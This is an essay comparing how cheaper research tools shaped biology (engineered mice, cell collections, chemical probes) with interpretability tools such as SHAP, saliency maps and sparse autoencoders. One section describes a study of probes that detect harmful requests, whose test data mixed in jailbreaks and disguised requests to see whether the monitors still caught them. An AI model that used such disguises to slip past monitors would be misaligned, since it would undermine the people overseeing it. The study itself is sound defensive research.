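The effect of low cost is easier to measure in biology than in interpretability, because some of the organisms that biologists study suddenly became much cheaper to use. Downloads of NNsight rose roughly tenfold in under two years, but interest in language models was growing too. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counted 90 papers on interpretability and analysis at two leading language-technology conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023. Download figures can't show how many researchers took up interpretability because of the lower cost, since some would have written their own hooks if nobody had released a library.

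Measuring that effect requires comparing a tool that became cheaper with similar tools that didn't. Economists have done this for laboratory mice and cell lines.

### Engineered mice

In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two kinds of engineered mouse. Oncomice carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer, while Cre-lox mice let researchers switch a chosen gene on or off in one type of tissue. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics needed a costly licence to use the mice and had to report their progress to DuPont every year. The US National Institutes of Health negotiated new terms in 1998 and 1999. After that, academics only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee for the mouse.

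In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) treated these agreements as a natural experiment. They paired each of 2,171 mice with the article that introduced it, which biologists customarily cite when they use the mouse. The agreements covered 130 of the mice (28 Cre-lox and 102 Onco). The comparison group was 1,895 knock-out mice, in which researchers have disabled a gene, and 146 mice with spontaneous mutations. Researchers could generally get both kinds without restrictions throughout the period.

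Their method, difference in differences, compares how citations changed for the two groups. In simplified form:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{affected}_{\text{after}} \,/\, \text{affected}_{\text{before}}}{\text{comparison}_{\text{after}} \,/\, \text{comparison}_{\text{before}}}$$

Murray and colleagues found that easier access to Cre-lox mice raised citations to Cre-lox articles by 30% relative to knock-out articles, after adjusting for each article's usual number of citations, its age and the calendar year. The effect grew from 22% in the first three years after an adjustment period to 43% later on. An invented example shows how the comparison works. Suppose citations to a typical knock-out article rise from 20 to 24 a year, or 20%, while citations to a typical Cre-lox article rise from 10 to 15.6, or 56%. If the 20% rise reflects growing interest in mouse genetics as a whole, the effect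 of easier access is 1.56 / 1.20 = 1.30, or 30%.

Most of the extra work came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had never cited the mouse before rose by 38%. Citations by those who had cited it before rose by 13%, which could have been chance. Papers citing the mouse also used 26% more keywords that nobody had yet linked to it, while their use of familiar keywords didn't increase.

The effect also depended on which obstacle the agreement removed. Cre-lox mice had been very hard to get, and easier access raised citations in basic-research journals by 120% but made no difference in applied ones. Researchers could already get Oncomice from a non-profit supplier, but using the mice without a licence risked a lawsuit, particularly for applied work. Removing that risk raised citations in applied journals by 57% and had no significant effect in basic ones.

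The estimates would be too high if the 130 mice had already been gaining popularity faster than the others. Aghion's lecture slides, *Économie de la science* (2016), report a test that found no sign of this. But with separate trends for the two groups, the immediate jump shrank to about 15% and was only weakly significant, and it was followed by extra growth of about 5% a year. Some labs may also have switched from knock-out mice to the newly available ones. This would exaggerate the effect, because each switch adds a citation to one group and removes one from the other.

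The published version of *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016) reports that opening access to engineered mice didn't reduce the creation of new ones. A reduction was possible because DuPont's restrictions might have encouraged people to develop new mice by giving them more control over the results.

### Cell lines in a public collection

Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied the transfer of three specialised collections to the American Type Culture Collection, a change that did not involve patents. The American Type Culture Collection is a non-profit library that tests the cells and microorganisms it receives, stores them and sends them to any qualified lab. Two of the collections moved because the institutes that kept them were short of money, and the third moved because the scientist in charge changed jobs. The transfers did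 not depend on how useful the cells were, so they came close to a random experiment.

The transfers affected materials from 108 articles. For each, Furman and Stern chose a comparison article on a similar subject from the same journal and year. After the transfer, citations to the 108 articles rose by 57% to 135%, depending on how they set up the analysis.

The 108 articles had over 220% more citations than the comparison articles across the whole period. Part of that gap existed because important materials are more likely to end up in a major collection, so simply comparing the two groups would overstate the collection's effect. Interpretability has the same problem. Google trained SAEs for its own models, which many people would have studied anyway, so the number of papers on Gemma 2 is a poor measure of what Gemma Scope added.

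The cells were already publicly available before the transfers, without patents or restrictive contracts. After the transfers, a lab no longer depended on a colleague's goodwill to get them, and someone had checked the cells. Checking matters because dozens of cell lines used in the 1970s turned out to be contaminated with HeLa, a fast-growing line from a single cancer patient, which cast doubt on years of cancer research.

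There is some evidence that the checking contributed to the rise. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports that citations rose by 70% for articles in leading journals and by 116% for those in lesser-known ones. Independent testing should be more valuable when a journal's name gives readers less reassurance. But articles in lesser-known journals may also have gained more because fewer people had heard of the cells. Furman and Stern can't fully separate better access from better checking, because the collection provided both.

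### Proteins with good chemical probes

Both of these studies found that easier access increases research. A group around the biochemist Aled Edwards looked at how the availability of tools affects what researchers choose to study. *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (Isserlin, Bader and colleagues, 2011) first examined citations for the 518 human protein kinases, enzymes that regulate other proteins and are common targets for drugs. The 50 most popular kinases in 2002 had received 84% of all kinase citations up to then. A complete list of human kinases came out that year, yet the same 50 still received 74% of citations in 2009. The 300 least popular received 5%.

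To find out why, they turned to the nuclear receptors, a family of 48 proteins that switch genes on or off in response to hormones and similar molecules. Researchers had discovered about 30 of them around the same time in the 1990s, without knowing what most did. Drug companies then looked for each receptor's chemical probe, a small molecule that activates or blocks only that protein. They found probes for some receptors but not others.

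By 2009, the 19 most-cited receptors all had a high-quality probe that any lab could buy, but only two of the other 29 did. Several of the neglected receptors had probes that worked poorly in cells or that nobody sold. Citations for a receptor tended to rise soon after a probe for it came out, and the paper that introduced the probe was often among the most cited for that receptor.

Isserlin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate causation from correlation here. Suppliers have more reason to sell probes for receptors that many labs already study, so a receptor's popularity could lead to a probe as well as result from one. The companies' success also depended on chemistry, and receptors that are easy to target may be easier to study for other reasons. This evidence is weaker than that from the mouse study, where a single agreement changed access to 130 mice for reasons unrelated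 to any one of them.

Three kinases, BRAF, PINK1 and LRRK2, were exceptions. They attracted few citations before 2002 and many by 2009, after genetic studies linked them to human diseases. Isserlin and colleagues suggest that a strong link to a disease makes developing the missing tools worth the time and money. In Akst's *Q&A*, an interview about the shorter version in *Nature*, Edwards named several other causes before he mentioned tools. He said that scientists get attached to their problems, funders prefer subjects with an existing community, and reviewers ask for more work on an unfamiliar protein. He recommended making more tools mainly because he thought that would be easier than changing universities and funders.

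A chemical probe that researchers can buy may not work as advertised. The biologist Philip Cohen and his colleagues tested a range of kinase inhibitors that companies sold as selective and found that the inhibitors' reputation for precision was mostly exaggerated, according to The Scientist's *Researchers Are Getting Specific About Protein Kinase Inhibitors*. If a researcher believes a chemical blocks one kinase when it blocks several, they may attribute a clear result to the wrong protein.

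### How an early success can narrow the search

Data from earlier work, like tools, can draw researchers' attention to one place. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when such data point to a project that is good but not the best available. They attribute the effect to free-riding, in which each researcher would rather take the known reward and let someone else test the alternatives.

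In an invented example, five researchers can choose among five projects in each of two rounds, and everyone sees the first round's results before the second. One project has a known value of 50. Of the other four, one has a value of 100 and three have a value of 10, but nobody knows which one has the value of 100.

A researcher who stays with the known project gets 50 in each of two rounds, for a total of 100. Trying an unknown project yields 32.5 on average in the first round. The researcher then has a one-in-four chance of having found the best project and switching to it for 100, so the second round yields 62.5 on average. The average total is only 95, so nobody explores. But if one researcher explored, the other four would average 112.5 each, and the group's average total would rise from 500 to 545.

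Now suppose the known project pays only 10. Everyone tries something else, and if they spread out over the four unknown projects, they are certain to find the best one. The group then earns 662.5 on average, which is more than it earns when the news about the known project is good, because then people stop looking.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the idea in a preregistered online experiment in December 2024. They report that revealing the value of an attractive project reduced both participants' earnings and the number of breakthroughs, and they attribute this to free-riding.

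They also looked at real research on the genetics of disease. Diseases for which early work found promising genetic targets were 16 percentage points less likely to yield breakthroughs than diseases for which it failed. To check whether other differences between the diseases explained this, they used the fact that some human genes have counterparts in laboratory mice. Those genes are cheaper to study, so researchers collect data on them first, whether or not they are the most important for a disease. This approach assumes that a mouse counterpart affects breakthroughs only by making data cheaper to collect. That could be wrong, since shared genes may also function differently from other genes. Competition between researchers weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

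### Wider use of one tool, narrower choice of subjects

These studies all suggest that researchers move towards whatever is easy to work with. Their findings seem to differ on whether this makes research more varied. After access improved, research using the mice gained new people and topics, while protein research stayed with a few familiar subjects.

The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Murray and colleagues counted new topics among the studies that cite a given mouse, while Isserlin and colleagues looked at how citations spread across a family of proteins. Suppose ten labs study ten different diseases, each with its own mouse, and all of them switch to one mouse that has become cheap. By Murray's measure, research has become more varied because that mouse gains nine new topics, but by Isserlin's it has become narrower because the field now relies on one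 mouse instead of ten.

The rest of the difference probably comes from what each change made easier. The agreements with DuPont gave researchers access to over a hundred mice at once, which they could use for their own questions. A chemical probe makes only one protein easier to study. The data in the streetlight study had an even narrower effect, because they made one particular project look worth pursuing.

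Among interpretability releases, a library that gives researchers access to thousands of models is more like the agreement with DuPont, while an SAE for one layer of one model is more like a probe. But researchers may still use only a few of those models, just as few biologists began to study kinases outside the first 50 once they had a complete list.

### What saliency maps, LIME and SHAP produce

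In machine learning, free packages made attribution methods popular before most of today's tools for language models existed.

A saliency map assigns a value to each pixel of an image. In the simplest version, the value for pixel $i$ is $|\partial f / \partial x_i|$, where $f$ is the model's score for a class such as "dog". A large value means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot. The software displays the values as a heat map, which shows the user which parts of the image the model is sensitive to.

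LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, and SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, can work from a model's outputs alone. Both run the model on altered versions of the input. Suppose a classifier estimates how likely a short review is to be positive, and its answers are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Words the classifier receives | Probability of "positive" |
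|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not good" | 0.1 |

SHAP relies on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who worked together. It adds the words in every possible order and averages the change that each word makes. With $n$ words, the score for word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

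where $N$ is the set of all the words, $S$ is a set of words already present and $v(S)$ is the model's output for that set. If "good" comes first, it raises the probability by 0.4. If it comes after "not", it lowers the probability by 0.3. Its score is the average, +0.05. The score for "not" is −0.45. Together they make −0.40, which is exactly the difference between the full review (0.1) and no words at all (0.5). A 20-word review has over a million subsets, so the software usually has to estimate the scores.

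LIME fits a simple linear model to the altered versions, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. If all four versions have equal weight, it produces the same two scores as SHAP here. Many users never look at the weight setting, but it can change the sign of a score. With weights of 1 for the full review, 0.5 for each single word and 0.25 for the empty text, the score for "good" falls from slightly positive to −0.07.

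### Why attribution packages spread

Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, used a language model to sort about 2,000 papers that apply interpretability methods to text. Researchers outside language technology rarely used methods that explain a model's internal components. They favoured SHAP and LIME, and Calderon and Reichart think this is probably because the software is easy to use.

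In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked researchers and practitioners which explanation methods they had used and why. Of the 34 people with experience of such methods, 24 had used attribution. People could give several reasons for their choice, and 18 mentioned ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 popularity, and 10 the rigorous research behind the method.

This is better evidence of motives than a download count, but it comes from a small group of people who had already adopted a method. It also lacks a comparison group, which the mouse study had, and ease may not be the main reason SHAP became more popular than its rivals. SHAP and LIME work with almost any model, and they explain individual predictions, which many users want. A doctor who wants to understand one patient's result has little use for a list of attention heads, even if it is easy to produce.

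### Sanity checks and over-trust

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that hardly changes can't be a good guide to it.

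Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed when the upper layers were randomized. Those maps look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, but an edge detector produces similar outlines without any access to the network.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) defended the methods, arguing that the images in the original tests confound the comparison. For example, if a picture shows one object on a plain background, a reasonable map might highlight the object for both the trained and the random network. Their experiments on simple tasks suggested that some of the original conclusions may reflect the choice of task more than a fault in the methods. If they are right, failing the test is weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing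 was never strong evidence for a method either, since a map can depend on the network's weights and still mislead.

A valid method can also mislead people who don't understand it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using two interpretability tools and surveyed 197 more. The tools were the SHAP package and a display of a generalised additive model, which is simple enough for people to inspect directly. Participants often trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. This happened even with the simpler model, so better mathematics alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

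### Formal limits and the dispute in 2026

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods that share two properties with SHAP. Their scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference value, and their scores for a sum of two models equal the sum of the two models' scores. For the kinds of model that neural networks can represent, such a method can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, such as predicting how changing a feature will affect the output.

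The invented review illustrates why. Deleting "good" raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, although the word's score of +0.05 might lead a user to expect a slight fall. SHAP has divided the prediction exactly as its rule requires, but the score averages two large effects in opposite directions, which nearly cancel. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the task first and then querying the model directly, which here means deleting the word and looking at the new output.

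The theorem shows that such methods can fail, but it doesn't show that they fail on most real inputs. Someone who only wants to divide a prediction among its inputs by an explicit rule can still use SHAP. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 respondents said that explanation methods had helped them significantly, and 11 said moderately. But 15 respondents said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight either hadn't evaluated whether it was faithful to the model or had assumed that it was. This makes it hard to know how much weight to give their reports that the methods helped, and people who found the methods useless may have been less likely to answer.

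Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should concentrate on definitions and evaluation before producing more methods. They also had a language model classify 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing a new method, 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve, and 11% as including a user study. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. Attribution was a topic of only 18% of the papers, while 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, a category that includes SAEs. Research interest had shifted away from attribution even though many practitioners still used it.

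They respond to the objection that deep learning also advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a theory. They answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because a better model made fewer mistakes on a test. Explanation methods have no agreed equivalent. This seems to be the strongest part of their argument, since a package can attract thousands of users without anyone finding out whether its explanations have improved.

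### How far the comparisons apply to language models

DuPont's licences most closely resemble the restrictions on closed models, or on the transcoders that researchers could use only with the author's permission. Opening these would probably bring in new people, as it did with the mice. Most interpretability releases removed practical obstacles instead of legal ones. TransformerLens, for example, saved labour, since GPT-2's weights had been free long before it existed. The contrast between Cre-lox mice and Oncomice still suggests that removing an obstacle mainly increases the research it was holding back. Libraries should therefore increase patching more than large-scale SAE training, which still needs a lot of computing.

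Interpretability has no full counterpart to the cell collection. Anyone can upload an SAE to HuggingFace without independent testing. TransformerBridge's list of verified models and Neuronpedia's published test results provide some assurance, but neither shows whether an explanation of a latent is correct. If much of the rise in citations came from trust in tested materials, free downloads alone might have a smaller effect than Furman and Stern found.

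Like a chemical probe, which covers a particular protein, a set of SAEs covers particular models, and both can be of poor quality. But drug companies tried to find probes for every nuclear receptor and failed for some, whereas a neglected open model usually lacks SAEs because nobody has paid to train them. Funders could fix that more easily than they could overcome the chemistry of a difficult receptor.

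The streetlight model assumes that people recognise a breakthrough when someone finds it. In interpretability, it is often unclear whether a result is a breakthrough, for the reason Moshkovitz and colleagues give. A researcher who tries an unfamiliar model or method may be unable to convince others that the result is better than the familiar one, which would make exploration even less rewarding than in the invented example.

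Attribution is the closest case in time and subject, but many of its users wanted to explain a prediction to a customer or colleague, while most people who study circuits and latents are researchers. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticise methods that claim to help users, not work on model internals aimed at scientific understanding. Researchers with access to the internals can also change a latent or an attention head and see whether the output changes as they predicted. Even so, an automatic label on a latent can seem as convincing as a heat map. Researchers have since applied randomised-network tests to SAEs as well.

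A researcher could use a design like Murray and colleagues' to measure the effect of an SAE release. For Qwen-Scope, they could count interpretability studies on the models it covers and on others in the same families, before and after its release in April 2026. The comparison could mislead, because the Qwen team may have chosen models that were already becoming popular. It's also too early to look at the results. Murray and colleagues treated the year of each agreement and the year after it as a separate period, to allow time for studies to be published.

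## Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods

In an invented example, a researcher always picks the method with the highest expected value per week of work. The researcher expects a result worth 12 points from method A and 5 from method B.

| | A: weeks | A: points per week | B: weeks | B: points per week | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | B |
| After a release for A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | A |
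| After a release for B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | B |

Each release reverses the researcher's choice between A and B without changing what either method can find out. The new choice is right if the researcher has valued the results correctly, because four B results in a month are then worth more than one A result. But if a simpler method that the researcher never ran would have earned 4 of B's 5 points, each B result adds only 1 point, and A was the better choice.

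A release can therefore draw researchers to an informative method or a weak one, depending on which method it makes cheaper and how well they have estimated its value. The value of SAEs was hard to estimate because nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare the latents with. From January 2025, several groups instead compared SAEs with simpler methods on tasks that people care about.

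### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind, which published Gemma Scope, ran one of these tests. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on its interpretability team posted their results on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. They tried to detect harmful user requests from a model's activations, using the residual stream at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

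An ordinary linear probe can use all 3,584 numbers in that residual stream, so it may learn accidental patterns in the training examples, such as a difference in punctuation, along with harmful intent. An SAE probe is a linear classifier that uses only the strengths of one or a few latents. If those latents stand for concepts such as violence or danger, the probe is less able to learn accidental patterns. The team therefore expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

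For training, they combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and kept the label "harmful" even when the jailbreak worked on the model. They also turned some harmful texts into innocent requests, for example by asking only how many words the text contains. This gave them 4,046 training examples. They used another 3,850 examples to test the probes out of distribution, meaning on prompts that differ systematically from the training data. These came from other collections and included jailbreaks and disguises that weren't in the training data, such as a request to repeat the text in capital letters.

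The team scored each probe by its AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 out of distribution, on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The best single SAE latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. An SAE probe with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kinds. The team had predicted that it would beat the linear probe on unfamiliar kinds, but it did distinctly worse.

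They wondered whether their SAEs were at fault. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. Fine-tuning them on real conversations closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data did about as well, as did several variations on fine-tuning.

Part of the remaining gap may come from the SAE losing information that matters mainly on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. In another experiment, the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, this lowered the score by only 0.0018 on new prompts of the familiar kinds, but by 0.048 out of distribution.

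The linear probe was nearly perfect, so no SAE probe could have beaten it by a noticeable margin, and the experiment could only show whether SAE probes came close to matching it.

SAEs did help the team find flaws in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless training examples seemed to fire on question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting questions. The team removed this and other differences in format before the main comparison. Removing them presumably helped the linear probe too, so the final scores understate what the SAEs contributed.

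### Whether the result counts against SAEs

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected in a discussion that he copied into the post's comments. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce probes that generalise much better. In his view, the team had instead tested the hypothesis that a classifier generalises better if it depends on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. The result would then show a limit of interpretability in general, in a setting where he saw no strong reason to expect it to help.

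Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, replied that if SAEs are justified on practical grounds, they have to be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a score slightly below the linear probe's, but he took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He said he had also lost confidence in SAEs because several other practical tests had failed and researchers kept finding flaws in them.

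Marks's point limits what we can conclude from the experiment about how well SAEs describe a model. But the linear probe is still the better choice for this task, whatever the cause of the gap.

Another commenter pointed out that an SAE might have learned the model's representation of harmful intent, which could differ slightly from the definition used for the labels. A probe trained on the labels would then have an unfair advantage. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. This would be a better test of SAEs as descriptions of a model, though researchers would still need to compare them with a linear probe trained to predict refusals. For a fair test, Marks suggested letting someone read the descriptions of the latents and decide which ones the probe may use.

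### Probes on 113 datasets

Because a single task might suit SAEs badly, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with simpler classifiers on 113 datasets. The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. The paper used Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, and four other standard classifiers.

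They wanted to know whether a researcher who already has the five baselines would gain anything from SAE probes. For each task, this researcher picks the method that does best on validation data and then uses it on the test data. In a hypothetical case, the best baseline scores 0.90 in validation and 0.88 on the test, while the SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.86. The researcher would pick the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test than with the baseline.

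With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly as a result. Kantamneni and colleagues hadn't expected SAEs to help much under such easy conditions, so they made the tasks harder in four ways:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They made one class as rare as 5% of the examples.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
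- They changed the kind of text between training and testing, on eight datasets.

SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in the first three conditions, and in the fourth they often did worse than logistic regression.

In one of the failures, an SAE latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it doesn't fire on the French phrase at all.

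Kantamneni and colleagues also tried a test close to the one Marks proposed, using a language model instead of a human reader. The model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and the researchers dropped the least relevant. This raised the out-of-distribution score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while on a third all eight latents seemed necessary. These gains were far smaller than the loss from the change in text.

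Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Its researchers pooled the latents, meaning that they took each latent's highest value across all the tokens of a prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. Pooling made SAEs look much better until the baseline could also draw on every token:

| Comparison | Share of datasets on which SAE probes won |
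|---|---|
| Last token only for both | 2.2% |
| Pooled SAE probe against last-token baseline | 19.6% |
| Pooling available to both | 8.7% |

The improved baseline learns which tokens to attend to. In the second row, SAEs win on about one dataset in five, but more than half of those wins came from SAEs having information that the baseline didn't.

SAE latents also exposed faults in these datasets. One dataset contains sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a latent that fires on bad grammar also fired on many sentences labelled grammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels, whereas people had contradicted 13% in an earlier check. Logistic regression also flagged the suspicious sentences. But on the sentences with wrong labels, the single latent gave the right answer considerably more often than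 logistic regression, although both had learned from the faulty labels.

In another dataset, a latent that fires on punctuation led the researchers to notice that AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They got the same clue from a linear probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active. The SAE's practical advantage was that Neuronpedia already had dashboards for its latents.

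### Steering a model's output

SAEs might be more useful for changing what a model does than for detecting what it represents. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of four layers, it used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer.

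A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read as fluent text ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A method that forces the concept into every sentence but neglects the instruction therefore gets a lower score.

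One of the simplest methods in the comparison is the difference in means. The researcher collects activations from texts that contain the concept ($H^+$) and from texts that don't ($H^-$), and subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

Adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations steers the model towards the concept. To detect the concept, the researcher checks how strongly new activations point along $w$. The method needs labelled examples, but a language model can write them. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept at less than $0.00006 each, or less than a cent per concept.

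| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a new method that trains one direction for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
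| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The difference in means beat SAEs at both detection and steering, but asking the model to mention the concept worked far better than either at steering. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but worse than SAEs at steering, which fits the earlier warning that a model may not use what a probe detects.

Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 between the two SAE rows, when Wu and colleagues ignored the published descriptions and picked the latent that best fitted their labelled examples. Much of the original failure at detection therefore came from the descriptions rather than the latents. They acknowledge this and say Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions are often about particular words and miss more abstract ideas. But choosing latents this way didn't improve steering.

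The detection task also seems to have been easy, since a classifier that only counts words, without using the model's internals, scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical biases in text written by language models. A high score in this column is therefore weak evidence that a method has found how the model represents a concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underestimated how well SAEs can steer. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each latent, they measured how well its activity predicted each tag, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag from each site. They also filtered out latents that looked unlikely to affect the model's output, but this made only a modest difference.

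With these latents, steering came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* on several of the sites. This is a large improvement, since in *AxBench* SAEs scored less than 0.2 on Gemma 2 9B and LoRA scored about 0.6. The SAEs still scored lower than prompting. They were nearly as good at getting the concept into the text, so the gap probably comes mainly from the other two ratings. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model.

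The comparison with LoRA isn't entirely fair. The LoRA score came from the original *AxBench* concepts, and the new tags seem easier to work with, since prompting also did better on them. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the pairs that their SAEs captured best, while Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for each concept on a list. The new result shows that some latents steer a model well, and that people can find them if they have good labels. It doesn't help much if the concept someone needs isn't among the 50 best. Anyone with labelled examples could also use the difference in means or fine-tune the model.

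### What quality scores miss

Someone who downloads an SAE usually has only its publisher's quality scores to judge it by. Most of these measure how well the SAE rebuilds activations with a given number of active latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory rebuild everything perfectly with one active latent at a time. Such an SAE would have a separate latent for every activation and would explain nothing.

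Karvonen and colleagues tested over 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. One measure tests whether changing some latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that people in Paris speak French. A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, was slightly worse than others at reconstructing activations but did best on five of the eight measures. The score of 0.99 that Neuronpedia lists for a Gemma Scope SAE, described earlier, measures reconstruction, so it is weak evidence of how well that SAE would do on these tasks. Karvonen and colleagues also note that simpler methods outperform SAEs on several of the tasks. They keep those tasks because they still help to compare SAEs with each other, so a high rank in *SAEBench* doesn't show that an SAE beats a simpler method.

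*MIB* tests whether SAE latents are good units for locating one step of a model's reasoning. To add 17 and 25, for example, a model may work out that it has to carry a one. Adding 30 and 47 requires no carry. If a researcher takes the part of the activation that records whether to carry and copies it from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of cases in which the answer changes as predicted.

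They compared three kinds of unit. The simplest were single entries of the residual stream, which they call neurons. The others were SAE latents from published suites and directions trained specifically for the step in question. The same automatic procedure picked the best entries and the best latents. These are the average scores across layers:

| Task and step | Model | Trained directions | Single entries | SAE latents |
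|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, which answer to give | Gemma 2 2B | 88 | 82 | 70 |
| Science questions, position of the answer | Gemma 2 2B | 76 | 63 | 54 |
| Science questions, which answer to give | Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 85 | 74 |
| Science questions, position of the answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 55 |
| Addition, carrying the one | Gemma 2 2B | 31 | 33 | 32 |
| Addition, carrying the one | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 |

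SAE latents did worse than single entries everywhere in the table except for addition on Gemma, where the two matched but no method worked well. This is a serious result for SAEs because their main purpose is to provide better units than single neurons. However, the result covers only the steps that the researchers chose to look for, and latents may still be easier for a person to read.

Tests of whether latents are readable also need a control. Researchers had already tested saliency maps on networks with random weights, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) did the same for SAEs. It found that latents can be interpretable even in these networks. A random transformer has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives, so a latent can fire reliably on one word and get an accurate description.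 Such a description isn't evidence that the model learned a concept in training.

To run this check on a downloaded SAE, a user would need a second SAE trained on a randomised copy of the same model. The suites described earlier come from trained models, so the user would probably have to train the second SAE. Free SAEs therefore make the first result easier to get but save almost none of the work of running this control.

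### Looking for something nobody has labelled

Most of these comparisons start with a concept that the researcher can name and illustrate with examples. SAEs should have more of an advantage when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, because training a linear probe requires labels. Smith and colleagues list some encouraging results of this kind, including help with auditing models and generating hypotheses about how two sets of labelled texts differ. Nanda wrote in the comments that most of the good applications he knew of were about discovery.

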